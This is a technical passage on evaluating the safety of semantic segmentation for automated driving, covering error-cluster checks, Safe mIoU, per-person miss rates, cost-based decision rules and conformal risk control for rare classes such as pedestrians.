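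The second step ignores a wrong pixel if it lies on a boundary in the true class map and its label matches one of the classes in the three-by-three block around it. Annotators can't place boundaries exactly, and the planner should keep a safety margin around objects anyway. That margin has to be large enough to cover these errors. If the town car's module places a person's feet one pixel too high at 40 metres, the computed distance grows by 1.2 metres, which still fits within the two-metre margin. Narrow objects are a problem because anything up to two pixels wide consists only of boundary. At 40 metres, two pixels span eight centimetres, so a network could miss a thin post entirely without being penalised.

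The third step slides a square window over the remaining errors. If the share of wrong pixels in any window reaches a limit α, the image is unsafe. The smallest window corresponds to the smallest object that matters at the chosen distance.

Checking one window size is not enough. Suppose the limit α is 40 percent and a three-by-three block has an error in each corner. Every two-by-two window in the block contains only one error (25 percent) and passes, but the three-by-three window contains all four (44 percent) and fails. The search therefore has to include larger windows, possibly up to the width of the image.

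To avoid trying every size, Cheng and colleagues use a bound. If an image contains C errors, a window with sides of k pixels can't reach the limit when

C / k² < α

With 10,000 errors and an α of 50 percent, the search can start at windows of 141 by 141 pixels, because even if all the errors fell into one window of 142 by 142, they would fill only 49.6 percent of it. If the worst window of 141 by 141 contains 1,000 errors, no smaller window can contain more, because every smaller window fits inside one of that size. Errors would then fill at most 1,000 / 45², or 49.4 percent, of a 45 by 45 window, so the search can jump straight from 141 to 44. It continues in this way until a window reaches the limit or the size drops below the smallest one that matters.

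*Safety Requirements for Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving* gives results for two Cityscapes images, with a smallest window of 20 by 20 pixels and an α of 50 percent. The method classifies one image as unsafe although 86 percent of its pixels are correct, and the other as safe at 84 percent. The two images illustrate the idea but are too few to validate it, and nobody tested whether a car would have hit anything in the unsafe one.

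The settings also need care. In the town car's camera, a child one metre tall and 30 centimetres wide is about 25 by 8 pixels at 40 metres. A 20-by-20 window can contain at most 160 of the child's pixels, which is 40 percent of the window, so the method would classify the image as safe even if the network had missed the child completely. Cheng and his co-authors suggest tall, narrow windows for thin objects such as pedestrians. A window five pixels wide and 20 tall would fit inside the child's outline, so the method would flag the miss.

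### Penalising dangerous confusions

As published, the cluster search treats all wrong labels alike, so a car labelled as a bus counts as much as a person labelled as road. The paper invites users to add weights.

Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2023), in *IDD-AW*, build such weights into the mIoU. Their dataset contains 5,000 images of Indian traffic in rain, fog, snow and low light, and it arranges the classes in a tree with four levels. The distance between two classes is half the number of steps from one to the other along the branches. Truck and bus are 1 apart, while pavement and motorcycle are 3 apart. Testers also choose a set of important classes. For an important class c, the safe score is

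S_c = N(c,c) / U_c − Σ (d(c,s) / n) × N(c,s) / U_c

The first term is the ordinary IoU. In the second term, N(c,s) is the number of pixels of class c that the network labels as another class s, d(c,s) is the distance between the two classes, n is the number of levels, and U_c is the denominator of the IoU for class c. For an unimportant class, the sum includes only pixels labelled as an important class. Safe mIoU is the average of S_c over all classes and ranges from −1 to 1.

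In the earlier example of 1,000 pixels, the network labelled 12 of the person's 20 pixels correctly and mislabelled seven as road and one as car, and U was 26. If road and car are both at distance 3 from person, the safe score is 12/26 − 3/4 × 8/26, or 23.1 percent, which is half the person's ordinary IoU of 46.2 percent.

Shaik, Nagar and colleagues (2024), in *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic*, report what happened when eight teams competed on this measure. These are the top three, with all scores in percent:

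| Team | mIoU | Safe mIoU | Bicycle, IoU | Bicycle, safe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KweenCoders | 68.32 | 64.73 | 17 | −6 |
| SixthSenseSegmentation | 68.54 | 63.52 | 12 | −20 |
| SemSeggers | 67.58 | 62.15 | 16 | −10 |

The winner would have come second on mIoU. The gaps are small, but all three of the best entries had negative scores for bicycles, which can't be seen in the averages. A negative score means that the penalties for bicycle pixels given distant labels outweigh the credit for bicycle pixels labelled correctly.

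A Safe mIoU is hard to interpret without the list of classes treated as important. In the 2023 paper, one network had an mIoU of 64 percent. Its Safe mIoU was 60 percent when only traffic participants were important and 51 percent when roadside objects were included. The competition's definition includes both groups, yet the comparable baseline network scores 60.56 percent on its leaderboard. The runner-up's score for pavement is 50 percent on both measures, while the baseline's falls from 48 to 16 percent. The organisers therefore seem to have penalised only errors involving traffic participants when they scored the teams. If so, part of the teams' apparent improvement over the baseline on pavements and traffic signs comes from a change in scoring.

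Distance in a class tree measures similarity of meaning, which is a poor guide to danger. Person, road and wall belong to different main branches, so labelling a person as road receives the same penalty as labelling a person as wall, although the first error is more dangerous. Breitenstein and colleagues better reflect danger with a cost matrix based on injury severity and accident costs. They group classes into drivable surfaces, static objects, vehicles and vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The highest penalty is for labelling a vulnerable road user as drivable, followed by labelling a vehicle as drivable.

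Testers can also count how often the most dangerous misclassification occurs. *Safety-oriented sidewalk and road segmentation for smartphone-based assistive navigation* (Calim, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) does this for software meant to guide blind pedestrians, where the dangerous error is to label road as sidewalk. One network had the best mIoU (71.5 percent), but another made the fewest of these errors (7.9 percent of road pixels).

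Their results also show how such a count can mislead. One training method reduced the error rate from 10.2 to 8.7 percent, but the IoU for pavement fell from 86 to 51 percent. A network that rarely uses the label "pavement" will rarely mislabel road as pavement. Similarly, a car's module could avoid labelling people as road by labelling half the street as people, so testers need to report false alarms alongside this count.

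### Counting people instead of pixels

A planner responds to individual people, so it makes sense to count misses by person. This is harder with semantic segmentation, because the class map may show a group of people as one region. Testers can use the annotators' outlines of individuals to measure how much of each person the region covers.

*Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving* (Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues, 2021) computes an adjusted IoU for each person. This measure compares the person with the predicted region that overlaps them, but leaves out of the union any pixels that correctly cover somebody else. If one region covers two neighbours almost perfectly, the ordinary IoU for each is about 50 percent, while the adjusted IoU is about 99 percent.

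One study tested a network with an mIoU of 83.5 percent on Cityscapes, one of the best scores at the time, on 50 synthetic street images containing 893 people. It also sorted the people by whether they were in zones that a car travelling at up to 50 km/h could reach while braking. The zones extend 12.5 metres ahead for emergency braking, 25 metres for normal braking and 50 metres for normal braking that starts late, and each zone includes the smaller ones.

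| Zone | People | Missed entirely | Adjusted IoU of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12.5 m | 32 | 1 | 3 |
| Up to 25 m | 95 | 1 | 12 |
| Up to 50 m | 305 | 15 | 125 |
| Whole image | 893 | 244 | 659 |

The network missed 27 percent of the people if any overlap counts as a detection, and 74 percent if a detection requires an IoU above 50 percent. A miss rate therefore can't be interpreted without its overlap threshold. The network may have done worse than usual because the images were synthetic.

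Brüggemann and colleagues conclude that most misses are irrelevant, since only 15 of the 244 people missed entirely were in any zone. That is fair for a single image, but the town car has to find the person between 40 and 26 metres ahead. Subtracting the second row from the third leaves 210 people in the outer part of the largest zone. The network missed 14 (7 percent) entirely, and 113 (54 percent) had an IoU of 50 percent or less. These rates are much worse than those for the people nearest the car, and they apply to the distances at which braking can still prevent a collision.

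The zones are placeholders that assume dry asphalt and leave out the paths of the car and the pedestrians. The shortest zone covers only the braking distance, but perception and brakes take time to respond, so the town car needs its last useful image at 21.7 metres even on a dry road.

The threshold for counting an object as detected should be based on the requirements of the component that uses the class map next. IoU falls when the predicted region is too large, although a few extra pixels around a person are rarely dangerous. It also counts a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist as missed, even though the planner still has an obstacle to brake for. The share of the person's pixels with an acceptable label is more relevant to the planner. Testers can report this share twice, once accepting only the label "person" and once accepting any obstacle label.

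In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) calculate a separate miss rate for nearby, clearly visible pedestrians. They argue that the most common test subset for pedestrian detectors can leave out someone standing directly in front of the car. They count pedestrians as nearby if they are within 22 metres, the distance a car at 30 km/h needs to stop on a slippery road, including 0.4 seconds of processing time and allowances for the car's front and a safety gap. A pedestrian at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in Cityscapes images. They also separate false alarms near real pedestrians from "ghost" detections, which are unrelated to any real pedestrian and disrupt driving more.

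These counts still treat each image separately. To count missed encounters, annotators must give each person the same identity in every frame, and testers must check whether the module ever met the requirement in three consecutive frames before it was too late. This can't be done with a test set of unrelated photographs, however many people it contains.

### Weighting by distance, path and speed

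Some measures give each error a weight that depends on the situation. Breitenstein and colleagues do this for individual pixels:

weighted IoU = correct pixels / (correct pixels + sum of the weights of the wrong pixels)

The weight of a wrong pixel combines five criteria. Two concern danger directly, namely the time until the car would reach that point and how serious the confusion is. The others raise the weight in crowded areas, for labels in unusual places, and where the network has low confidence. In the image with the partly relabelled person, the weighted mIoU is 56.03 percent instead of 60.67.

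The confidence criterion makes sense for the paper's purpose of finding difficult images, but it is wrong for approving a module because it gives less weight to high-confidence errors. A person labelled as road with high confidence lowers the score less than one labelled as road with low confidence. Averaging also remains a problem. Over the whole validation set, the weighted score was slightly higher than the ordinary one, at 80.35 against 80.23 percent.

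Most of the recent work concerns detectors that place boxes around objects. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025, first appeared in 2020) proposes a metric that predicts each object's movement and marks an undetected object as critical if it comes closer than a safety distance. The distance is calculated using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for how much room a car must leave.

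Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) found that test unsatisfactory in dangerous situations. In *EPSM*, they replace it and also score lane detection. They multiply how urgent a missed object is by how severe a collision would be. The worst miss counts 16 times as much as each remaining miss, and the second worst counts four times as much. In one simulated scenario, the perception system misses a car that is about to hit the automated vehicle. Over 28 frames, the safety score for objects drops from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

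Such a measure should include speed because, by the severity formula, a 40-year-old pedestrian has about an 80 percent probability of serious injury at 50 km/h and 34 percent at 30 km/h. The urgency rule suits pedestrians less well, because it treats them as critical only within the distance they can walk in four seconds, or five to six metres. If the rule were applied literally, the person in town would become critical less than half a second before the car arrived. This problem doesn't appear in the experiments because every collision in them is between two vehicles.

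Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors in physical units. For a missed object, they compute the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any point during the miss. If the object stands still at distance R and the system takes time t to react, this is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

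With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car that first detects the person in town 30 metres ahead must brake at 3.7 metres per second squared to stop before reaching them. If it first detects them 20 metres ahead, it must brake at 6.1 metres per second squared, slightly more than the wet road in the example allows.

One way to score a false alarm is to multiply the needless braking by its duration, which gives the speed lost. This can reverse a ranking based on the number of false alarms. In one comparison, a system that detected 36,239 ghost cars (cars that weren't there) caused more needless braking in total than one that detected 40,172, because its ghosts lasted longer.

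Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors fell below the thresholds for critical effort, and many of the remaining errors were also harmless. About 90 percent of the missed cars flagged as requiring critical braking were outside the vehicle's path, because the first filter checks only whether two vehicles could physically meet and doesn't take lanes into account. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend their measures for screening errors but advise against using them for certification.

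*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and whether it is no further away than the object. A box that is too large or too close receives a small penalty, while one that is too far away receives a larger penalty.

None of these box measures works directly on a class map, because a class map doesn't separate objects or record distances. The objects' true positions have to come from annotation, lidar or a simulator, and false alarms have to be grouped into connected regions.

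| Measure | Built for | What must change for pixels |
|---|---|---|
| *A Comprehensive Safety Metric* | Tracked boxes | Decide whether an object is missed from the share of its pixels with an acceptable label |
| Gamerdinger and colleagues | Boxes and lane lines | The same, with the edge of free space in place of lane lines, and a new urgency rule for pedestrians |
| Kaul and colleagues | Tracked 3D boxes | Follow missed people and ghost regions from frame to frame, and filter by the planned path |
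| Liao and colleagues | 3D boxes | Replace coverage of the box with coverage of the outline, and compute distance from the lowest labelled pixel |
| Feifel and colleagues | 2D pedestrian boxes | Replace box overlap with pixel coverage (the sorting by visibility already uses segmentation) |

### Checking the weights against driving

Each of these measures contains numbers that somebody chose. Brüggemann et al. admit that their zones lack a scientific basis, and Breitenstein et al. say that no cost matrix is generally accepted. Nobody has shown that a 20-pixel window or a factor of 16 for the worst miss is right. A developer could adjust these numbers until a product passes.

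The mIoU has the same weakness, because weighting all classes equally is also a choice. But a safety measure is meant to reflect danger, so it needs evidence that its scores track what happens on the road. Liao's team found some evidence of this for models that detect objects with bounding boxes, by comparing the models' scores with the collision rates of simulated vehicles that used them. The correlation was 0.699 for mean average precision, the usual detection score, and 0.925 for a score that includes the team's safety measure.

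They also retrained the perception part of an end-to-end driving network with a related measure that gives more weight to the near side of each object. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent, although the standard detection score fell by about one point. This is better evidence than the correlation because they changed the training objective and the planned driving improved. Still, both results come from the people who designed the measures. A correlation across whole models also gives little information about the rare, persistent misses that dominate the budget for the person in town.

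The papers that introduce the pixel measures do not report testing whether those measures track the harm caused by a module's errors. Such a test would be fairly simple to run. A simulator feeds the planner the true class map in one run and the module's class map in another, with everything else unchanged. The difference in where the car stops, or in the speed at which it hits a person, is the harm done by the module's errors. If a pixel measure ranks a dozen modules in nearly the same order as this difference does, its weights are useful. The result holds only for that planner, so the manufacturer has to repeat the test when the planner changes.

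Until somebody does this, weighted scores are best used to find errors worth examining. A pass mark should rest on counts, such as missed encounters, whose limits come from the hazard derivation. Those limits also depend on assumptions about braking, delays and how often people step into the road, but a manufacturer can measure these.

### Measures to report together

A module can score well on any one of the measures below and badly on another, so a supplier should report them all for the same module version and test data, separately for each ODD condition. Calibration, which is how well the module's confidence matches how often it is correct, needs its own measures.

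| Measure | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Share of encounters missed | People the module overlooks until it is too late, like the one in the grey coat |
| Share of people missed per frame, by distance and height | Weakness with distant people and children, early in development |
| Share of people's pixels labelled road, in and beside the path | Free space that extends through a person |
| Largest dense cluster of errors in the path | Holes in kerbs, barriers and other things that annotators don't outline one by one |
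| Error in the distance to a person's feet | Late braking for someone the module has found |
| False alarms per hour, and the speed lost to them | Needless braking, and modules that find more people only by labelling too much as person |
| IoU for each class, and mIoU | A general decline after retraining |

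## Setting and meeting error limits for rare classes

Work on rare classes starts with the class list, because a limit on missed people means little until the manufacturer has defined what the "person" class includes. If some annotators label a wheelchair as part of its user and others label it as a separate object, testers can't measure how often the module misses wheelchair users.

### Which classes the driving task requires

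Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, derived a class list from the German road traffic regulations. They listed what the regulations require of a car and which objects each requirement applies to. A car may have to yield to other traffic participants but not to wild animals, so the two need separate classes. They merged kinds of object that call for exactly the same behaviour.

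They then split some classes again for safety, according to how badly a collision would hurt someone and how erratically the object may move, as children and animals do. Finally, they added classes that people can tell apart by sight, such as trees and walls.

The paper counts 49 legal and safety classes and 100 perceptual ones. Its breakdown adds up to only 45 and 80, so the totals are approximate, but the list is still far longer than the benchmarks' lists. Mapillary Vistas, the largest segmentation list it identifies, has 66 classes, and many benchmarks evaluate only 19. The legal list also leaves out the different types of traffic sign, which could add more than 300 classes.

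According to Mori and colleagues, most confusions between legal classes would make the car break a rule. They found only two cases where the wrong class would be an acceptable, cautious substitute. This is a good reason to base the list on behaviour, though they used only one country's law and did not test whether a car drives better with their classes. Some classes are places, such as built-up areas, which a car can look up on a map.

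Splitting a class into narrower ones leaves fewer training examples for each. A reasonable compromise is to add an output class only where the planner would act differently, and to have annotators mark subgroups such as wheelchair users and children so that testers can score them separately.

Each class also needs a written definition, because the same name can cover different objects. In *HSI-Drive v2.0* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and colleagues, 2024), "pedestrian" includes cyclists, motorcyclists and animals, whereas Cityscapes has a separate class for riders. A recall of 70 percent for pedestrians therefore means different things in the two datasets.

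### What ordinary driving data lacks

For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), annotators searched 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets for 90 rare classes, including wheelchairs, pushchairs, people with sticks or crutches, police officers and eight kinds of live animal. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50. If a class appeared in 250 of those images, a random sample the size of the Cityscapes training set (2,975 images) would contain about two images of it.

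Finding these objects took annotators over 7,000 hours, at more than a minute per image, and the project lasted eight months. The annotators drew boxes, so a segmentation team would still have to trace the outlines.

Search software could reduce the work, but Embacher and colleagues call current retrieval performance unsatisfactory, even though training on their data improved it considerably. They also warn that automatic pre-selection may leave out the difficult examples. For instance, a search tool may miss the person in the grey coat at dusk for the same reason the module might.

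### Why training favours common classes

The standard training loss for each pixel is −log p, where p is the score the network gives to the pixel's true class. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pixels, few of which show people. *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) reports 13 million person pixels and 1.5 billion pixels of drivable surface, a ratio of about 1 to 115, in a Volkswagen dataset of 20,000 images from towns, country roads and motorways.

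Suppose a certain kind of grey patch belongs to a person 20 percent of the time in the training data and to the road the other 80 percent. The average loss is lowest if the network gives the patch scores of 0.2 for person and 0.8 for road. These scores are correct, but because the module picks the class with the highest score, it labels every such patch as road, including those that belong to a person.

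Position in the image has a similar effect. No pedestrians appeared in the upper part of the Volkswagen images, so Chan and colleagues expect the network to be biased against finding people there. A pedestrian might appear in that area when the street climbs ahead of the car.

### Remedies in the data and the loss

Collecting more images of rare classes is the most direct remedy, because it gives the network new information about what they look like. A simulator can generate any number of images of wheelchair users at dusk, with perfect labels. But the network may learn how simulated images look, so any improvement must be confirmed on real images.

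Re-sampling repeats images that contain a rare class. This works less well for segmentation than for classifying whole images, because every image of a person also contains a lot of road. If half the images contain people, and people fill 2 percent of the pixels in each, they make up 1 percent of all pixels. Training only on the images with people would raise that share to 2 percent. Cropping images around the people raises it further but removes some of the surroundings that help the network recognise them.

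A class-weighted loss multiplies −log p by a weight for the true class, often one divided by the class's frequency. With frequencies of 0.01 for person and 0.33 for road, the weights are 100 and about 3. The scores that minimize this loss for the grey patch are proportional to 0.2 × 100 for person and 0.8 × 3 for road, which gives person a score of 0.89. The patch is now labelled person, but the score no longer matches the 20 percent of such patches that show people. Any later component that treats scores as probabilities has to correct for this.

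Weighting doesn't guarantee good results either. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues used inverse-frequency weights on 752 images from a camera that records 25 colour bands. Pedestrians made up 0.48 percent of the labelled pixels. Their network found 70 percent of the pedestrian pixels, compared with 99 percent of the road pixels. They report no results without weights, so the effect of the weights is unknown.

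Overlap-based losses score each class by how well the predicted and true regions coincide. The Dice loss, for example, is one minus the ratio of twice the overlap to the sum of the two areas. A small class then counts as much as a large one. Within a class, however, a large person nearby can still outweigh a small one far away, as with a pooled IoU.

### Three rules for choosing a label

A manufacturer can also change the rule that turns the network's scores into labels, without changing the network itself. The usual rule picks the class with the highest score, so it labels the grey patch as road. The score, or posterior, is the probability of a class given the image. If the scores are accurate, picking the highest one minimises the number of wrong pixels.

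The maximum-likelihood rule divides each score by the class's frequency in the training data:

person: 0.2 / 0.01 = 20
road: 0.8 / 0.33 = 2.4

The patch becomes person, because such patches are more typical of people than of roads once the abundance of road is taken out.

A cost rule starts from the consequences. If p is the probability that the pixel shows a person, labelling it person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cost(false alarm), and labelling it road has an expected cost of p × cost(miss). Person is the cheaper choice when

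p > cost(false alarm) / (cost(false alarm) + cost(miss))

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. The grey patch is labelled as a person once a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) gives the same threshold as 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss.

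The maximum-likelihood rule implicitly sets how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In this two-class example, its threshold is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.33), or about 3 percent, which is right if a miss is 33 times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody chose that ratio; it comes from the class shares in the dataset. If the manufacturer added motorway images that halved the share of person pixels and left the share of road unchanged, the ratio would double to 66. It is better to state the ratio openly and keep it fixed when the dataset changes.

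Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* that the usual rule also implies costs, because it treats labelling a person as road and labelling road as a person as equally bad. They argue that setting these costs is an ethical decision, and they don't recommend particular values. A German ethics commission holds that protecting individuals comes before all utilitarian considerations. One strict reading of this principle would never allow the module to label a person as anything else. That would make the cost of a miss infinite and the threshold zero, so the module would label the whole image as person.

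With more than two classes, a table sets a penalty for each possible confusion, and the module picks the class with the lowest expected penalty. A manufacturer can then set a higher penalty for labelling a person as road than for labelling a person as wall.

No decision rule can correctly label a person's pixels if the network scores them close to zero for person. If the coat's pixels score 0.001 for person and 0.99 for road, even the maximum-likelihood rule labels them as road.

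### Misses avoided and false alarms added

On 200 test images from the Volkswagen dataset, the maximum-likelihood rule cut the share of person regions that the network missed entirely from 36 to 17 percent. Average recall for persons rose from 48 to 73 percent, while precision fell from 61 to 37 percent. The network predicted 857 person regions instead of 289, although the images contained only 368. The mIoU fell from 68.8 to 63.6 percent, so a requirement based on mIoU would have favoured the rule that missed about twice as many person regions.

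Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) followed up with *MetaFusion*, which aims to remove the extra false alarms. For each region that the maximum-likelihood rule labels as human and the usual rule does not, a second, much smaller model predicts whether the human label is correct, using the network's uncertainty, the region's position and the classes around it. If the model predicts a false alarm, the method keeps the usual rule's label. The table shows results for pedestrians and riders in the 500 Cityscapes validation images, with two versions of the network.

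| Network and rule | Misses | False alarms | False alarms added per miss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, usual rule | 839 | 865 | – |
| Smaller network, maximum likelihood | 476 | 4,885 | 11.1 |
| Smaller network, maximum likelihood with filter | 553 | 1,606 | 2.6 |
| Larger network, usual rule | 679 | 774 | – |
| Larger network, maximum likelihood | 421 | 3,003 | 8.6 |
| Larger network, maximum likelihood with filter | 508 | 1,272 | 2.9 |

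Combining the filter with a milder adjustment for class frequency reduced the smaller network's false alarms to 1.7 per avoided miss, but left 611 misses. The filter is clearly worth having, although it also rejected some of the real people whom the maximum-likelihood rule had recovered. Only the move to a larger network reduced both false alarms and misses.

A bicycle next to a doubtful region was the strongest sign that the region was real. That makes sense for riders, but the filter may reject lone pedestrians more often. The published counts combine riders and pedestrians, so a manufacturer that uses such a filter should count them separately.

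In *The Ethical Dilemma*, Chan and colleagues compared equal error costs with an "altruistic" cost table, in which missing a person costs up to 1,000 times as much as the least costly errors. In the part of the image where the road usually is, the altruistic table raised recall for person pixels from 94.98 to 99.81 percent but lowered precision from 89.87 to 41.12 percent. The share of missed person pixels fell by a factor of 26, while the number of pixels wrongly labelled person rose by a factor of about 13. Most of the person pixels that the network missed under equal costs belonged to people who were partly hidden, for example behind cars, where a pedestrian may be about to step into the road.

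### Conformal risk control

With a cost rule, the manufacturer sets the costs and finds out the miss rate afterwards. Conformal risk control, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) in *Conformal Risk Control*, starts from the miss rate. The steps for the class person are:

1. Set a target α for the average share of a person's pixels that the module may miss, such as 10 percent.
2. Collect n labelled images that played no part in training.
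3. For a threshold t, label every pixel with a person score of at least t as person, and calculate the share of person pixels missed in each image.
4. Use the highest t for which

n/(n + 1) × (average share missed) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

B is the largest possible loss for one image, which is 1 here. With 400 images and a target of 10 percent, the average share missed on those images must not exceed 9.8 percent.

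The extra term covers the next image, whose loss is unknown. The method assumes that this image and the n calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new image is therefore as likely as any other to be the worst of the n + 1. If the average loss over all n + 1 images stays within the target even when the new image is assigned the worst possible loss, the expected loss on a new image is also within the target. This holds for any network, but one with poor scores needs a lower threshold and produces more false alarms.

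The basic method requires a loss that never rises as the threshold falls. The share of missed person pixels meets this condition, because lowering the threshold only adds to the pixels labeled as person. IoU and precision can rise or fall as the threshold drops, so the basic method can't guarantee them.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images of polyps, using 1,000 calibration images and a target miss rate of 10 percent. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87 percent. Mossina, Dalmau and Andéol (2024), in *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation*, extended the method to street scenes with many classes by giving each pixel a set of labels. At a threshold of 0.15, for example, the grey patch would get both labels, road and person. The planner then needs a rule for such pixels, and treating them as free space would ignore the possible person.

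They also warn that a team must fix the target before anyone looks at the calibration data. If the team wants to experiment with targets, it needs a second calibration set for the final threshold.

If the loss counts an image as a failure whenever the prediction set for even one pixel lacks the true class, almost every pixel ends up with almost every label. For the person in town, the loss could be 1 for a missed encounter and 0 otherwise. However, *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) notes that the method needs at least B/α − 1 calibration examples, where B is the maximum loss and α is the target risk. For a target of 10⁻⁸, that is about 100 million encounters. Conformal risk control can therefore tune a threshold, but it can't prove that the module meets the budget.

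### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee is an average over images, so low error on common scenes can offset high error on rare ones. Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026), in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, demonstrated this on Cityscapes with a target miss rate of 10 percent, where a miss is a pixel whose true class is absent from its set of labels. They grouped images by how much road was visible, reasoning that images with little road tend to contain more important objects.

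| Method | Average miss rate | Worst group | Labelled area compared with true area |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all images | 9.6% | 18.7% | 2.9 times |
| A threshold for each group | 8.9% | 10.2% | 51 times |
| One threshold, rare groups weighted more | 4.3% | 10.1% | 6.8 times |

Separate thresholds protect each group, but when groups are small they produce regions too large to be useful. With only 19 calibration images, the term B/(n + 1) takes up 5 of the 10 percentage points of allowed error, even if the module misses nothing. The weighted method is a sensible compromise, but it guarantees only that the weighted average meets the target, so a single group can still exceed it.

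The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, while a manufacturer calibrates once and installs the result in every car. In the polyp experiment, the miss rate varied between splits with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, partly because the test sets were small. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) uses a stricter alternative, Learn-then-Test, for comparison. It ensures with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, that the calibrated threshold meets the target. It tends to be more cautious, but it is much better suited to a requirement that tests must support at 95 percent confidence.

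Either guarantee can fail when conditions change. Taylor and colleagues calibrated a detector that draws boxes around objects, using images from clear days and a target of 20 percent missed objects. At night, it missed 28 to 36 percent. Separate thresholds for night brought the rate back to the target, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The car would also have to select the right threshold for the conditions, and the team failed to isolate fog when it tried to recognise the weather from camera images alone.

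In theory, the bound loosens in proportion to how much the new images differ statistically from the calibration images, but nobody knows that difference for weather the car hasn't encountered yet. Giving more weight to calibration images that resemble the new conditions may not be enough. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026), which sets a separate limit for each organ in medical scans, notes that this weighting corrects only for changes in the images, while the relation between image and label may also have changed.

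### Separate limits for groups and false alarms

Rare groups, like rare conditions such as dusk on wet roads, need their own limits because an overall average can hide frequent misses in them. The system should be no more likely to miss a wheelchair user in the car's path than anyone else, so the limit per encounter should be the same for every group.

Few manufacturers will have enough wheelchair users in their data to demonstrate such a limit directly. It helps to group all people together when testing the tight limit on people mislabelled as road, and to set a looser limit for wheelchair users mislabelled as some other obstacle. Testers then check each subgroup for signs that the system performs worse on it than on the rest.

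The limit on false alarms can also be derived from injuries, because needless braking hurts people. Suppose the fleet in the town example, which drives 30 million hours a year, makes one needless emergency stop per 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of those stops injures someone in the car or in the car behind. That makes 30,000 stops and 30 injuries a year, while the budget allows only about three failures to respond to a person. To keep injuries from needless stops to three a year, the fleet could make no more than one such stop per 10,000 hours.

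At ten frames a second, 10,000 hours amount to 360 million frames. The smaller Cityscapes network produced 1.7 false human regions per image even with the usual rule. Many false alarms will be tiny, short-lived or away from the car's path, but tracking, path checks and other sensors must still remove almost all of them before they cause an emergency stop.

This is why the cost rule suits the braking decision better than single pixels. If a missed person in the path is injured half the time, and all injuries count equally, a miss is 500 times as bad as a needless stop and the threshold is 0.2 percent. Applying a ratio of that size to every pixel would probably produce more false person pixels than correct ones, as the altruistic cost table did. The same ratio can work for a tracked object after several frames and a check against the lidar, provided the module passes on its scores as well as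 its labels.

The car can also respond in stages. A weak sign of a person might be enough to slow from 50 to 30 km/h, which does little harm if nobody is there. The lower speed also shortens the stopping distance, so the module has more time to confirm or dismiss the detection.

*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for passing perceptual uncertainty on to the driving agent. The study trained a simulated car on top-down segmentation maps from which other vehicles were sometimes removed. Without other information, the car learned to drive defensively all the time. When it also received a signal showing which vehicles were missing, it adapted its driving to the situation and generally finished faster. The signal was always correct, which no real module can match. The experiment also never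 added objects that weren't there, so it doesn't show how the car would handle false alarms.

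## Objects that belong to no trained class

No class list covers everything that can appear on a road. A lost tyre or a fallen load still receives the label of a trained class, because softmax assigns probability only to those classes. The wrong label can also have high confidence. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin et al., 2019) shows a tiger that a leading network of the time confidently labelled as a person.

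Road is the most dangerous label for a tyre, as it is for a person, because the car may then hit the tyre at full speed. It is also a likely label. A tyre 60 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres high, lying 40 metres ahead of the town car, fills about 15 by 5 pixels. It appears as a small dark patch surrounded by road, and most such patches in the training images are probably shadows, stains or repairs.

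Whether an object is dangerous depends more on where it is than on how unusual it is. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a traffic cone, which is harmless at the roadside but a hazard in the lane. *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for 3D data, counts an object outside its 19 classes as unknown if it is on or right beside the drivable surface, and leaves out permanent off-road fixtures such as bus shelters.

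### How detectors find unknown objects

Most detectors give each pixel a score for how poorly it fits the known classes, and flag the pixel if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is one minus the highest softmax value. It requires no retraining, but softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. A road pixel with raw scores of 10, 6 and 5 for road, car and person gets a softmax value of 0.98 for road. A tyre pixel with scores of 3, −1 and −2 gets the same value, although it fits every class much less well. The energy score preserves this difference:

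E = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

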